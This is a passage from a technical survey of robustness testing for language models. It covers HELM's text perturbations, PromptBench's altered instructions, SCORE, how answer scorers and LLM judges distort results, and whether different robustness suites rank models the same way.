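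A word list can't reliably swap English pronouns because their forms don't match one to one. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) points out that "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", while "his" corresponds to both "her" and "hers". Swapping in gender-neutral "they" can also require a different verb form. Swaps can also erase information. "He met her at the bank and she lent him a coat" becomes "She met her at the bank and she lent her a coat", which leaves unclear who got the coat.

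Name swaps could also cause correct answers to be marked wrong in the scenario where models answer factual questions from memory. For example, a question might be who wrote the song "Yesterday", with Paul McCartney as the recorded answer. If "Paul" is on the list, the rule about editing recorded answers would change the recorded answer to the name of a person who doesn't exist, and a model that answered correctly would lose the point. The appendix doesn't mention an exception for real people.

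### How closely the three scores moved together

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated across models in every scenario, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. Liang and colleagues found the link with fairness surprising because some earlier studies had reported a trade-off. They also suspected that part of the pattern came from their choice of scores.

A strong correlation across 30 very unequal models is compatible with real differences in fragility between two models of similar accuracy. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy and mostly follows it. On the question-answering scenarios, models typically lost 5 to 10 points under either kind of perturbation. If many models had accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%, and each lost a random 5 to 10 points unrelated to its accuracy, the correlation between the two scores would still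 be above 0.99.

HellaSwag has a case of this. Cohere's largest model scored 81.1% and a Microsoft and NVIDIA model called TNLG v2 scored 1.2 points less. Under the fairness swaps Cohere's model fell to 66% and TNLG v2 only to 67.8%, so they changed places. The largest drops that Liang and colleagues describe are bigger still:

| Scenario | Model | Perturbation | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
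| CivilComments, comments mentioning Black people | OPT (175B) | Robustness | 51.3% | 8.8% |
| NarrativeQA | TNLG v2 (530B) | Robustness | 72.6% | 38.9% |
| RAFT | text-davinci-002 | Fairness | 66.7% | 40.0% |
| CivilComments, comments mentioning White people | OPT (175B) | Robustness | 50.8% | 24.3% |
| CivilComments | text-davinci-002 | Fairness | 66.8% | 46.3% |
| CivilComments | TNLG v2 (530B) | Robustness | 60.1% | 40.9% |

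TNLG v2 was the third most accurate model on NarrativeQA, and the paper does not explain its 33.7-point drop. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the paper's later remark that, apart from HellaSwag, none of the most accurate models had an especially large drop in question answering.

OPT was at chance on this two-way task before any perturbation. Liang and colleagues stress its alarming figures because platforms use such classifiers to remove comments. A model that guessed at random on each version would get both right 25% of the time, which is about what OPT managed on comments mentioning White people. A score of 8.8% is too low for random guessing. One likely explanation is that MildMix tipped the model from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving the other, so it was rarely right both times. That is a real instability, but it is weak evidence of how well OPT recognises toxic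 comments about either group.

The fairness and robustness rows are not directly comparable either. The robustness recipe produces one mixed copy of each item, while the fairness test covers dialect, race and gender, which gives a model more chances to fail. But many items contain no name, pronoun or listed dialect word, so their fairness copies are identical to the originals. The appendix does not give the share of items that each swap changed.

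The 5-to-10-point drops are larger than the noise in most of HELM's scores. Each prompt includes up to five solved examples, and Liang and colleagues repeated the runs with three different sets of them. For 24 of the 28 models in this comparison, the best and worst runs typically differed by less than 3 points. Some scores varied much more. On questions about a supplied passage, for example, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets, a spread larger than almost any effect typos would have.

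### Whether anyone checked the items

Liang and colleagues describe no human rating or filtering of the perturbed items. They relied on keeping the edits mild and on leaving out tasks where the right answer was hard to specify. This is reasonable for MildMix, since Romanou and colleagues later found few invalid items after similar edits. It is much less reasonable for the fairness swaps, which change who a text is about and can also change the recorded answer.

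People wrote the contrast sets, which makes them generally more trustworthy, despite the doubtful question about *The Fate of the Furious*. The group published every prompt and model reply, so outsiders can still do the check that the project skipped. They could best start with the items that models got right as written but wrong after a name or pronoun swap, since bad labels would be concentrated there.

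### What the later leaderboards kept

The 2022 evaluation is now called HELM Classic, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. CRFM has since built many other leaderboards with the same software. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists, among others, Lite, Capabilities, Safety, Arabic, MedHELM for medicine and ToRR for reasoning about tables, each with its own configuration file. The list does not indicate which of them apply the perturbations.

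CRFM's other publications suggest that the perturbations did not become a standard part of HELM. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes the leaderboard's seven benchmarks and its prompting and sampling choices, and perturbations are not among them. The project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples of measurements beyond accuracy, but not robustness. ToRR has "robustness" in its full title, but it is about tables, and the title alone doesn't show that it uses MildMix.

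The code also has a separate Chinese mixture for the CLEVA benchmark. This mixture combines typos at a 5% rate with synonym swaps at 30%. One of its typos turns "I want to buy a new phone" into "I want to buy a new collection", because the two words sound alike in Mandarin. The Chinese mixture is harsher than the English one, which has no synonym swaps, so their results can't be used to compare a model's robustness across the two languages.

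HELM Classic is thus the only one of these leaderboards that clearly reports the scores described in the 2022 paper. For any other, a tester can check the configuration file for a data augmentation setting, the name HELM's code uses for perturbations. Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, a guide marked as possibly out of date, shows how to turn them on for a new test. Its sample settings keep the original items, add perturbed versions of the test items, and leave the solved examples in the prompt unchanged. The prompt therefore contains several unperturbed examples followed by one perturbed question, whereas a careless typist would probably make errors throughout.

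HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers maintain the code and the existing leaderboards stay online, but CRFM will not add features or results. The policy warns that some tests may stop working as companies change or retire the models behind their APIs. Anyone who wants a MildMix score for a newer model will have to run it themselves, and the four edits are simple enough to reimplement in an afternoon.

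## Perturbing the instructions to a language model: PromptBench

HELM and the suites before it alter the text that a model has to judge or answer. A tester can instead alter the instruction that accompanies the text and leave the test items unchanged. Zhu and colleagues did this with models from 2023 and found large drops in performance. However, some of their altered instructions no longer meant the same thing, and later studies found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from programs that misread the models' replies.

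### One instruction in front of every item

Suppose a test has 872 film reviews, the size of SST-2's validation set, and each one follows the instruction "Classify the review as 'positive' or 'negative'". A typo in the instruction affects all 872 items, while a typo in one review affects only that item. If "negative" becomes "negatve", a model that copies the label exactly will answer "negatve" to every bad review, and a scorer that requires the exact word "negative" will mark those answers wrong. Accuracy would fall by about half even if the model had judged every review correctly.

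Testers need many perturbed instructions to draw general conclusions about how a model handles them. Putting a different typo in each of 872 reviews tests the model on 872 typos, but misspelling the one instruction used with all of those reviews tests it on only one perturbed instruction. Adding more reviews makes that one result more precise but doesn't show how the model would handle another misspelled instruction, so the number of instructions matters more than the number of reviews.

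The search for a damaging edit changes in the same way. Instead of an edit that defeats the model on one item, Zhu and colleagues look for a single edit δ to the instruction *P* that does the most harm over the whole dataset:

max over δ of Σ *L*( *f*([*P* + δ, *x*]), *y* )

Here *f* is the model, *x* an item, *y* its label and *L* a measure of how wrong the answer is. The sum runs over all items, and constraints limit how much the edit δ may change the original wording. Finding one edit took about 100 passes through the data on average, so the group used samples of at most 1,000 items from each dataset, and smaller ones for OpenAI's models.

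### One name, two projects

The study now called *PromptRobust* first appeared as *PromptBench*. An overlapping group then gave that name to a much broader Python library for evaluating language models (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A paper that cites "PromptBench" may therefore be referring to either the robustness results or the software.

The library covers 12 tasks and 22 datasets, and testing robustness is only one of its uses. Users choose a dataset, a model and one or more instructions, then supply a function that extracts the answer from the model's reply. The library includes the study's seven attacks and a set of ready-made altered instructions, so testers don't have to run the search themselves. The study and the library both call these altered instructions "adversarial prompts", but they imitate careless or unusual wording and are not designed to make a model produce harmful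 text.

### Seven ways to alter an instruction

One original instruction reads "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by the topic. The table shows how each attack changed it. Each drop is the relative drop described earlier, averaged over models and datasets, so 33% means a loss of a third of the original score.

| Level | Attack | What it does | Example | Average drop |
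|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Makes typos | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Makes typos | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms | "calculate the address" | 31% |
| Word | BertAttack | Swaps in words that BERT suggests | "calculate the sum" | 33% |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string | "related to KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% |
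| Sentence | StressTest | Adds an irrelevant statement | "and false is not true" | 11% |
| Semantic | Translation | Rewords through another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

For the semantic-level attacks, the group had GPT-4 write ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages, including Arabic and Korean, then translated them into English with Google Translate. The paper's introduction gives an average drop of 39% for word-level attacks, but the results support only the 31% and 33% in the table.

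The study covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, from sentiment and grammar to translation and mathematics. For each model and dataset, the group attacked three instructions of each of four types with all seven methods, producing 84 altered instructions. Five models and 13 datasets would give 5,460, but two models could not do four of the datasets at all, so the total is 4,788.

The four types of instruction either stated the task directly or gave the model a role, such as "mathematics instructor", and came with or without three solved examples. Roles made almost no difference, but the average drop was about 21% with examples and 33% without. Solved examples may help because they still show the model what an answer should look like when a damaged instruction no longer does.

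Zhu and colleagues probably inflated the performance drops by writing ten instructions of each kind and attacking only the three that scored best. Even a harmless rewording of those three would tend to score lower than the original. On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, ChatGPT averaged 77.5% on unaltered instructions, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If that deviation reflects differences between wordings, the best three of ten would average about 85%, and replacing them with ordinary ones would look like a drop of about 9%, compared with the reported drop of 25%.

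### Results on the models of 2023

On average, Vicuna lost 69% of its score and Llama 2 lost 51%. ChatGPT lost 18%, Flan-T5-large 13%, and both GPT-4 and Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, lost 8%. The figures for Vicuna and Llama 2 mean little, because both models did worse than guessing on some tasks before any attack. For example, Llama 2 got 14.9% on QNLI.

GPT-4's low figure calls for caution for a different reason. Attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much, so the researchers tested it with the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. A direct attack would very likely have found instructions that hurt its performance more.

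Instructions built against one model generally did much less harm to others. BertAttack lowered ChatGPT's score by 34%, but the same instructions lowered Flan-T5-large's score by only 5% and Flan-UL2's by 8%. BertAttack instructions built against Flan-T5-large lowered ChatGPT's score by 18%. Typos built against one of these three models never lowered another's score by more than 4% on average. The ready-made instructions in the PromptBench library are therefore a weak test of a model they were not built against, and a good score on them is poor evidence that an attacker would fail.

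### A fragile model or a broken instruction

In the example above, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". That request would confuse a person too, so a wrong reply may show only that the instruction was bad. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) raise this objection in *SCORE*, where they say the attacks are potentially unrealistic and may considerably change the meaning of the text.

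Zhu and colleagues expected the objection and asked five volunteers to compare 100 altered instructions with the originals. They left out the sentence-level attacks, which only add text. The volunteers found at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful", but accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", which is unclear. The 85% appears to be an average over all the attacks judged, so the figure for word replacement alone could be lower. If the 100 instructions were divided evenly among the five attacks, each had only 20, too few to measure its acceptance rate precisely.

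The group also recalculated the drops without the unacceptable instructions. The average fell from 31% to 29% for TextFooler and from 33% to 31% for BertAttack. Almost all of the drop remained, but this may not answer the objection, because the volunteers had judged only 100 of the 4,788 instructions and it is unclear how the group decided which of the others to exclude. The average for CheckList's random strings rose from 12% to 16%, although nobody had judged those, so the recalculation must have changed more than the quality of the instructions.

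The study also tested GPT-4 on AdvGLUE items preceded by altered instructions. On the film reviews, GPT-4 scored 63.5% with the original instructions, 66.2% with DeepWordBug's typos, 2.0% with TextFooler's replacements and 0% with BertAttack's. The last two scores are so far below chance that they suggest broken instructions. The replies may have contained no label the scorer could recognise, or the new wording may have asked for something else.

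The transfer results are partial evidence against this. Every model should fail when given a meaningless instruction, but Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2 performed well under the word replacements that had made ChatGPT fail. However, Google trained the Flan models on many tasks with varied wordings, so they may recognise a familiar task from the test item alone, whatever the instruction says.

The typo results are the easiest part of the study to trust, because readers can still tell what a misspelled instruction means. For the four models that could do the tasks, typos lowered scores by 2% to 14% on average. The drops from word-level attacks probably reflect both real fragility in the models and bad instructions, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Testers who use these attacks should read every altered instruction, which is much less work than reading altered test items because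 there are far fewer instructions.

### Ten natural wordings in SCORE

Nalbandyan and colleagues at NVIDIA take a simpler approach. They wrote ten ordinary instructions for each dataset, without trying to find damaging ones, and ran every model on all ten. Their SCORE framework covers MATH (5,000 competition problems) and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. The code is part of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a common tool for testing language models. The paper prints every instruction, so readers can judge whether the wordings are equivalent.

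SCORE reports the mean, lowest and highest accuracy, along with a consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that match. Ten wordings of a question give 45 pairs. If a model answers C under eight wordings and D under two, 28 pairs match on C and one on D, so the consistency rate is 29 out of 45, or 64%. Like other measures of unchanged answers, it does not measure whether the answers are right.

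The group also ran one fixed instruction five times with random sampling, so the effect of wording can be set beside ordinary randomness. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, ten wordings | Consistency, ten wordings | Accuracy, five repeats | Consistency, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 69.5 to 73.9 | 79.8 | 72.6 to 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54.8 to 68.3 | 72.0 | 65.6 to 67.1 | 74.8 |
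| Mistral Large | 49.9 to 68.5 | 70.2 | 65.3 to 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 34.6 to 44.8 | 49.1 | 44.4 to 44.9 | 92.5 |

Both Llama models changed their answers almost as often when the wording stayed the same as when it varied, so wording alone can't explain their low consistency. Qwen-2 7B gave nearly the same answers on every repeat but often changed them when the instruction changed. Accuracy varied far more between wordings than between repeats for all four models.

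Much of that variation came from one instruction, which told the model to reply with only a single letter and also to conclude with a sentence beginning "The best answer is". Every model did unusually badly with it on the multiple-choice sets, and Nalbandyan and colleagues exclude it from their later analysis. Without it, Llama-3.1 70B's lowest score on MMLU-Pro is at least 63.6%, and its range shrinks from 13.5 points to less than 5.

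One plausible explanation is that the instruction rules out working through the problem in writing, while four of the other nine invite the model to think step by step. The contradiction may also have caused scoring errors. SCORE takes the answer from the closing sentence, so a model that obeyed the first half of the instruction and wrote only "C" might get no credit. The group deliberately kept the extraction simple because they also wanted to test whether models follow the requested format. That is reasonable, but it means SCORE's ranges combine reasoning failures with formatting failures.

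### How much comes from the scorer

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of this. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each instruction, and scored the answers in two ways. One was a fixed rule, which for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. The other used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read the whole reply and decide whether it matched the recorded answer.

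On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rule gave Gemma-2 an accuracy anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point and the average accuracy about 90%. (The paper also says that the judged accuracies spanned 17 points. Twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 was probably meant.)

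A language model is not always needed to grade answers. For the MATH problems, the group's rule could recognise equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models with five prompt wordings, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their scorer gave credit only if the first character of the reply was the right letter, so a reply that began with "Let" or "The" failed however it ended. On ARC-Challenge, five models averaged 79.6% over the other four wordings and 14.2% with the reasoning instruction, which is worse than guessing. To isolate the effect of the scorer, they scored the same replies again. Searching the replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the 14.2% average to 75.5%. Having each model finish its existing reasoning with a single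 letter raised it to 80.8%, so the scorer caused the whole drop.

The other four wordings still produced wide gaps. On film reviews, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 8 points and Mistral-7B's by 50. The widest gap, 92 points, came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained to write out its reasoning first. This looks like the same scoring fault, which was repaired only for the reasoning instruction. These gaps can't be treated as evidence of fragility until someone rescores the replies to the other four wordings.

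Changing the scorer can raise one model's score and lower another's. On cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 got 86.6% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when it used the generated reply, while Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. In another test from the same audit, which scored only the final line of the reply, switching between no examples, four examples and step-by-step reasoning changed the scores of ten models by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40.

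Part of this sensitivity also comes from instructions that don't specify the possible answers. Many studies of sensitivity use bare prompts, which give the review and a word like "Sentiment:" but never mention the labels. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten bare prompts with ten that state the task and the labels, using six Llama models and three datasets. When the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B had to write its answer to film reviews, it averaged 14.2% with bare prompts and 91.3% with full ones, and the standard deviation fell from 15.4 points to 1.3. Full instructions did not always help. When the study compared label probabilities instead, the base version of Llama-3.2 3B did worse on film reviews with full instructions than with bare ones (77.6% against 82.6%), and its scores varied more.

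Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence on average accuracy supports this, but their human check is less reassuring. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some wordings and wrong under others. On the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, the share was 48%. Gains and losses cancel in an average, but this does not help a user who asks one question in one wording. Without repeated runs of the same wording, it is unclear how many of these differences the wording caused.

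### When the scorer is a language model too

When a language model scores answers, its verdicts can depend on how its instruction is worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. In one task, the judge decides whether a statement is true after reading either "Is this statement factually correct?" or "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each wording. The researchers subtracted the disagreement between identical requests from the disagreement between differently worded ones, much like the noise baseline described earlier.

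Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction exceeded the threshold the group had set for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. The group had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that answered both wordings correctly would have appeared inconsistent, so anyone comparing wordings should check that "yes" means the same thing in each.

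In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave five judge models an original instruction and four rewordings for each kind of judgement, across 12 datasets. On average, people rated pairs of these instructions 76 out of 100 for how far they asked for the same evaluation. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 across repeated runs of one fixed instruction and 0.80 for human annotators working from the reworded instructions. The judges' average across wordings was 0.40 in the paper's results table but 0.24 in its text.

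Kappa may understate how consistent these judges are, because it counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement. But the lowest average for any type of judgement, 0.26, came from a yes-or-no question about the quality of a dialogue. Judges were more consistent when they had something definite to check, averaging 0.69 when they rated whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied and 0.47 when they compared an answer with the correct one.

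This doesn't invalidate the result of Hua and colleagues, who used the same judging instruction for all 12 wordings within each benchmark. A poorly worded judging instruction would have tended to shift all 12 scores together and leave the spread between them small. The judge's wording matters more when two laboratories each write their own judging instruction and compare accuracies. A tester who uses a judge should write the judging instruction before seeing any results, keep it fixed for every model and wording, and publish it with the raw replies so that others can score them again. Where the recorded answer is a letter or a number, a careful matching rule avoids the problem.

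## Comparing models: whether suites agree on the ranking

A tester who has robustness scores for several models usually wants to know which model to choose and whether another suite would lead to the same choice. This involves three questions: whether an edit that hurts one model also hurts the others, whether two suites rank the same models in the same order, and whether the robustness ranking differs from the ranking by ordinary accuracy, since it is of little use if it doesn't.

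Typos can hurt every model without changing the ranking. If they lowered each model's accuracy by exactly 10 points, the models would rank the same on misspelled text as on clean text. In the published data, most of the agreement between rankings comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among models of similar strength, the rankings agree much less, and sometimes not at all.

### Six models on GLUE and AdvGLUE

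Wang and colleagues give average scores for six pretrained models on GLUE and AdvGLUE. The table sorts them by GLUE score.

| Model | GLUE | Rank | AdvGLUE | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 1 | 41.69 | 5 | 16 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 2 | 60.86 | 1 | 1 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 3 | 59.22 | 2 | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 4 | 50.21 | 4 | 0 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 5 | 56.82 | 3 | 4 |
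| BERT | 85.76 | 6 | 33.68 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If *n* is the number of models and *S* the sum of the squared differences in rank, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *S* is 22 and *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 132/210, or about 0.37. The correlation is low almost entirely because of ELECTRA. Among the other five models it is 0.9.

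Six models provide very little evidence about whether the rankings agree. Of the 720 possible orderings, 179 have a correlation of at least 0.37 with the GLUE ranking, so a random ordering would do this well about a quarter of the time. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. It would take about 30 models for a correlation of 0.37 to pass the usual significance test. Wang and colleagues also tested four models with special training for robustness, and including them raises the correlation to 0.53. However, six of the ten models are versions of BERT or RoBERTa, so together they provide a good deal less evidence than ten independent models would.

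The same calculation can compare two kinds of item within AdvGLUE. On typos, the order is DeBERTa, T5, ALBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, BERT. On the CheckList items, which test negation and the order of events, the order is T5, ALBERT, DeBERTa, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, BERT. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ is 0.83. Chance would produce at least that much agreement only about 3% of the time, so the two kinds of item probably have something in common. Small score differences can change the exact figure, though. T5 and ALBERT are a third of a point apart on typos, and swapping them would lower ρ to 0.77.

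Other parts of AdvGLUE agree less. Results on typos and on the ANLI items, which people wrote to fool particular models, correlate at 0.32. Rankings also depend heavily on the base task. DeBERTa came first on RTE, the small inference task, and fifth on film reviews, and the two tasks' rankings correlate at only 0.2. An average over AdvGLUE hides these differences.

### Whether the same edit hurts every model

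Romanou and colleagues ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped their perturbations into four kinds, including padding (extra spaces, quotation marks or newlines around the question) and augmentation (added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase). The table gives the drop in points for five of the models under the worst perturbation of each kind.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
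|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits, such as typos and split words, lowered all eight models' scores by between 6 and 10 points. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21. The ranking of models by score drop also differs between the two kinds of edit, with a correlation of only 0.29, because GPT-5 lost the second most to word-level edits and the least to padding. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but GPT-5's two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has a single level of robustness.

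Perturbations can change the ranking when they hurt some models more than others. Among the six open-weight models, a single perturbation altered the order in 63% of cases. This count treats a swap between two nearly tied models the same as a collapse, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so some swaps may be run-to-run variation. Their rank correlations show how much the order changed. Without solved examples in the prompt, splitting words or putting spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original ranking, about what two swaps between neighbours would produce. Padding with quotation marks or newlines gave 0.63 to 0.67, about what one model falling three places would produce.

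In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and ran 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the models' rankings stayed relatively stable.

The two results are compatible. Paraphrases were also among the mildest edits for the open-weight models in the other study. The 34 models' averages range from 87% for Mistral Large down to 24% for six models that were guessing among four options, so no paraphrase will lift a guessing model past Mistral Large. The top four are within about 3 points of each other, so a stable ranking of all 34 is little help in choosing among them.

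### Two suites on the same models

Nobody seems to have run any two of the six suites covered here on the same models and compared the rankings. The closest work compares AdvGLUE with its successor.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on a model. Two of the tests are AdvGLUE, for which the paper uses 576 items, and AdvGLUE++, which has 38,054 attack items for the same five tasks. The paper reports both for 16 models. When the models are ranked by their average score across the five tasks, the two tests' rankings have a correlation of 0.94. The four models accessed through an API (DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o) are in the same order in both rankings.

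This figure is high, but agreement is easier to get here because the two tests share their tasks and much of their method, and the models' AdvGLUE averages range widely, from 8.5% to 76.8%. Among the top seven models on AdvGLUE, the correlation is 0.75. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter model built for Arabic, ranks seventh on one test and fourth on the other.

Deniz and colleagues also ran a test that rewrites film-review sentences in other styles, including Shakespearean English, the Bible and tweets. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Across the 15 models in their overall table, scores on the attack items and the restyled reviews correlate at 0.74. But the nine models that did best on the attack items all scored between 86.2% and 89.5% on the restyled reviews, and among those nine the correlation is −0.12. The apparent agreement therefore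 comes entirely from including the six weaker models. DeepSeek Chat, for example, ranked first on the attack items but eighth on the restyled reviews.

In an earlier study, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship directly. They tested models on film reviews under the altered instructions from PromptRobust, on AdvGLUE++, on 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart, and on 100 items from DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset. They reported that the correlation between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness was neutral for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral 8x7B.

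Those correlations compare ways of handling the input, not models. For each model, Yang and colleagues tried three or four methods, such as passing the input on unchanged or having a language model clean it up first. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1, then fitted a line through the results. The "correlation" is the slope of that line. It shows whether a method that helps a model handle attacks also helps it handle unfamiliar text, but the rescaling makes a gain of 1 point look as large as a gain of 20. At least one of the scores is also doubtful. The table lists an accuracy of 0.600 for Llama 2 7B on DDXPlus with rewritten inputs, beside a recall of 0.160 and an F1 of 0.180. Accuracy and recall match in nearly every other entry for the two out-of-distribution sets, so the true accuracy is probably 0.160.

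Their baseline accuracies, in percent, are more useful for ranking:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust, film reviews | 70.7 | 77.4 | 80.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 44.1 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| Flipkart | 71.3 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| DDXPlus | 14.0 | 21.0 | 37.0 |

The suites rank the three models in the same order, except for a gap of 0.4 points on AdvGLUE++. This agreement would be expected if the larger models were simply better, and two random orderings of three models match one time in six.

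Two tests can also agree because of the way they are scored. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which pairs of benchmarks rank the models alike. Sharing a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject such as reasoning or refusal. When they only distinguished benchmarks that use a judge from those that don't, the effect of a shared subject disappeared. None of their categories is robustness, but two robustness suites that both rely on a judge may also agree because of the judge.

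Desai and colleagues also compared their rankings with HELM's for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both projects had run. On ten benchmarks, the average rank correlation (ρ) was 0.74. On the other four, where a free-text answer had to match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because HELM included solved examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not. Both averages are crude, because three models allow only four possible values of ρ per benchmark (leaving ties aside), but the two projects still ranked the same models differently on those four benchmarks.

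### What a robustness ranking adds to accuracy

HELM's accuracy and worst-case scores were almost perfectly correlated across 30 models of very different ability. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that robustness develops on its own once a model masters a task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness.

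One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 versions that varied the wording, the number of solved examples, stray characters and the sampling temperature. A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer every time. Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

Most of that variation is between datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on film reviews and 45% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and models are less consistent on questions they can't answer. Someone choosing a model for one task wants to know whether two models with the same accuracy on it differ in robustness. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%, a gap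 too large to be chance. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues treat this as an exception to a strong trend, but it is the main finding for someone choosing between those two models.

They also reproduce results for 14 models from ToRR, a table-reasoning benchmark, so a reader can check the claim one dataset at a time. On WikiTableQuestions, accuracy and robustness rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.93). On FinQA, a set of financial questions, ρ is only 0.38, mainly because Llama 3.1 8B answered 4% of the questions correctly but had the highest robustness score. ToRR's robustness score measures how little a model's result on each item varies, so a model that is wrong every time scores very well. Without Llama 3.1 8B, ρ rises to 0.74. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3 were one point apart in accuracy and 8 points apart in robustness.

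Accuracy therefore predicts robustness well over a wide range of models but poorly between close competitors. These findings concern mild edits, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusion may not extend to strong attacks. ELECTRA's drop on AdvGLUE suggests the same.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. The makers of a robustness suite could run the same comparison. If the suite's ranking correlates better with ordinary accuracy benchmarks than with other robustness suites, the suite is mostly measuring general ability.

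### Why two suites disagree

Two suites can rank models differently because their base tasks differ, as when one uses film reviews and the other uses natural language inference. A tester should rule this out first by computing the correlation between the suites' rankings on the *unperturbed* items before looking at the perturbed scores. If that correlation is low, the perturbations may have nothing to do with the disagreement.

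Surrogate models have a different effect on rankings. Models related to the surrogate do badly together and can fall below chance, as BERT did on AdvGLUE's film reviews. A version of BERT trained to resist attacks scored even lower there, at 25%. BERT was also the weakest model on GLUE, so its poor result may partly reflect real weakness. Removing every relative of the surrogates would show whether the other models keep their order.

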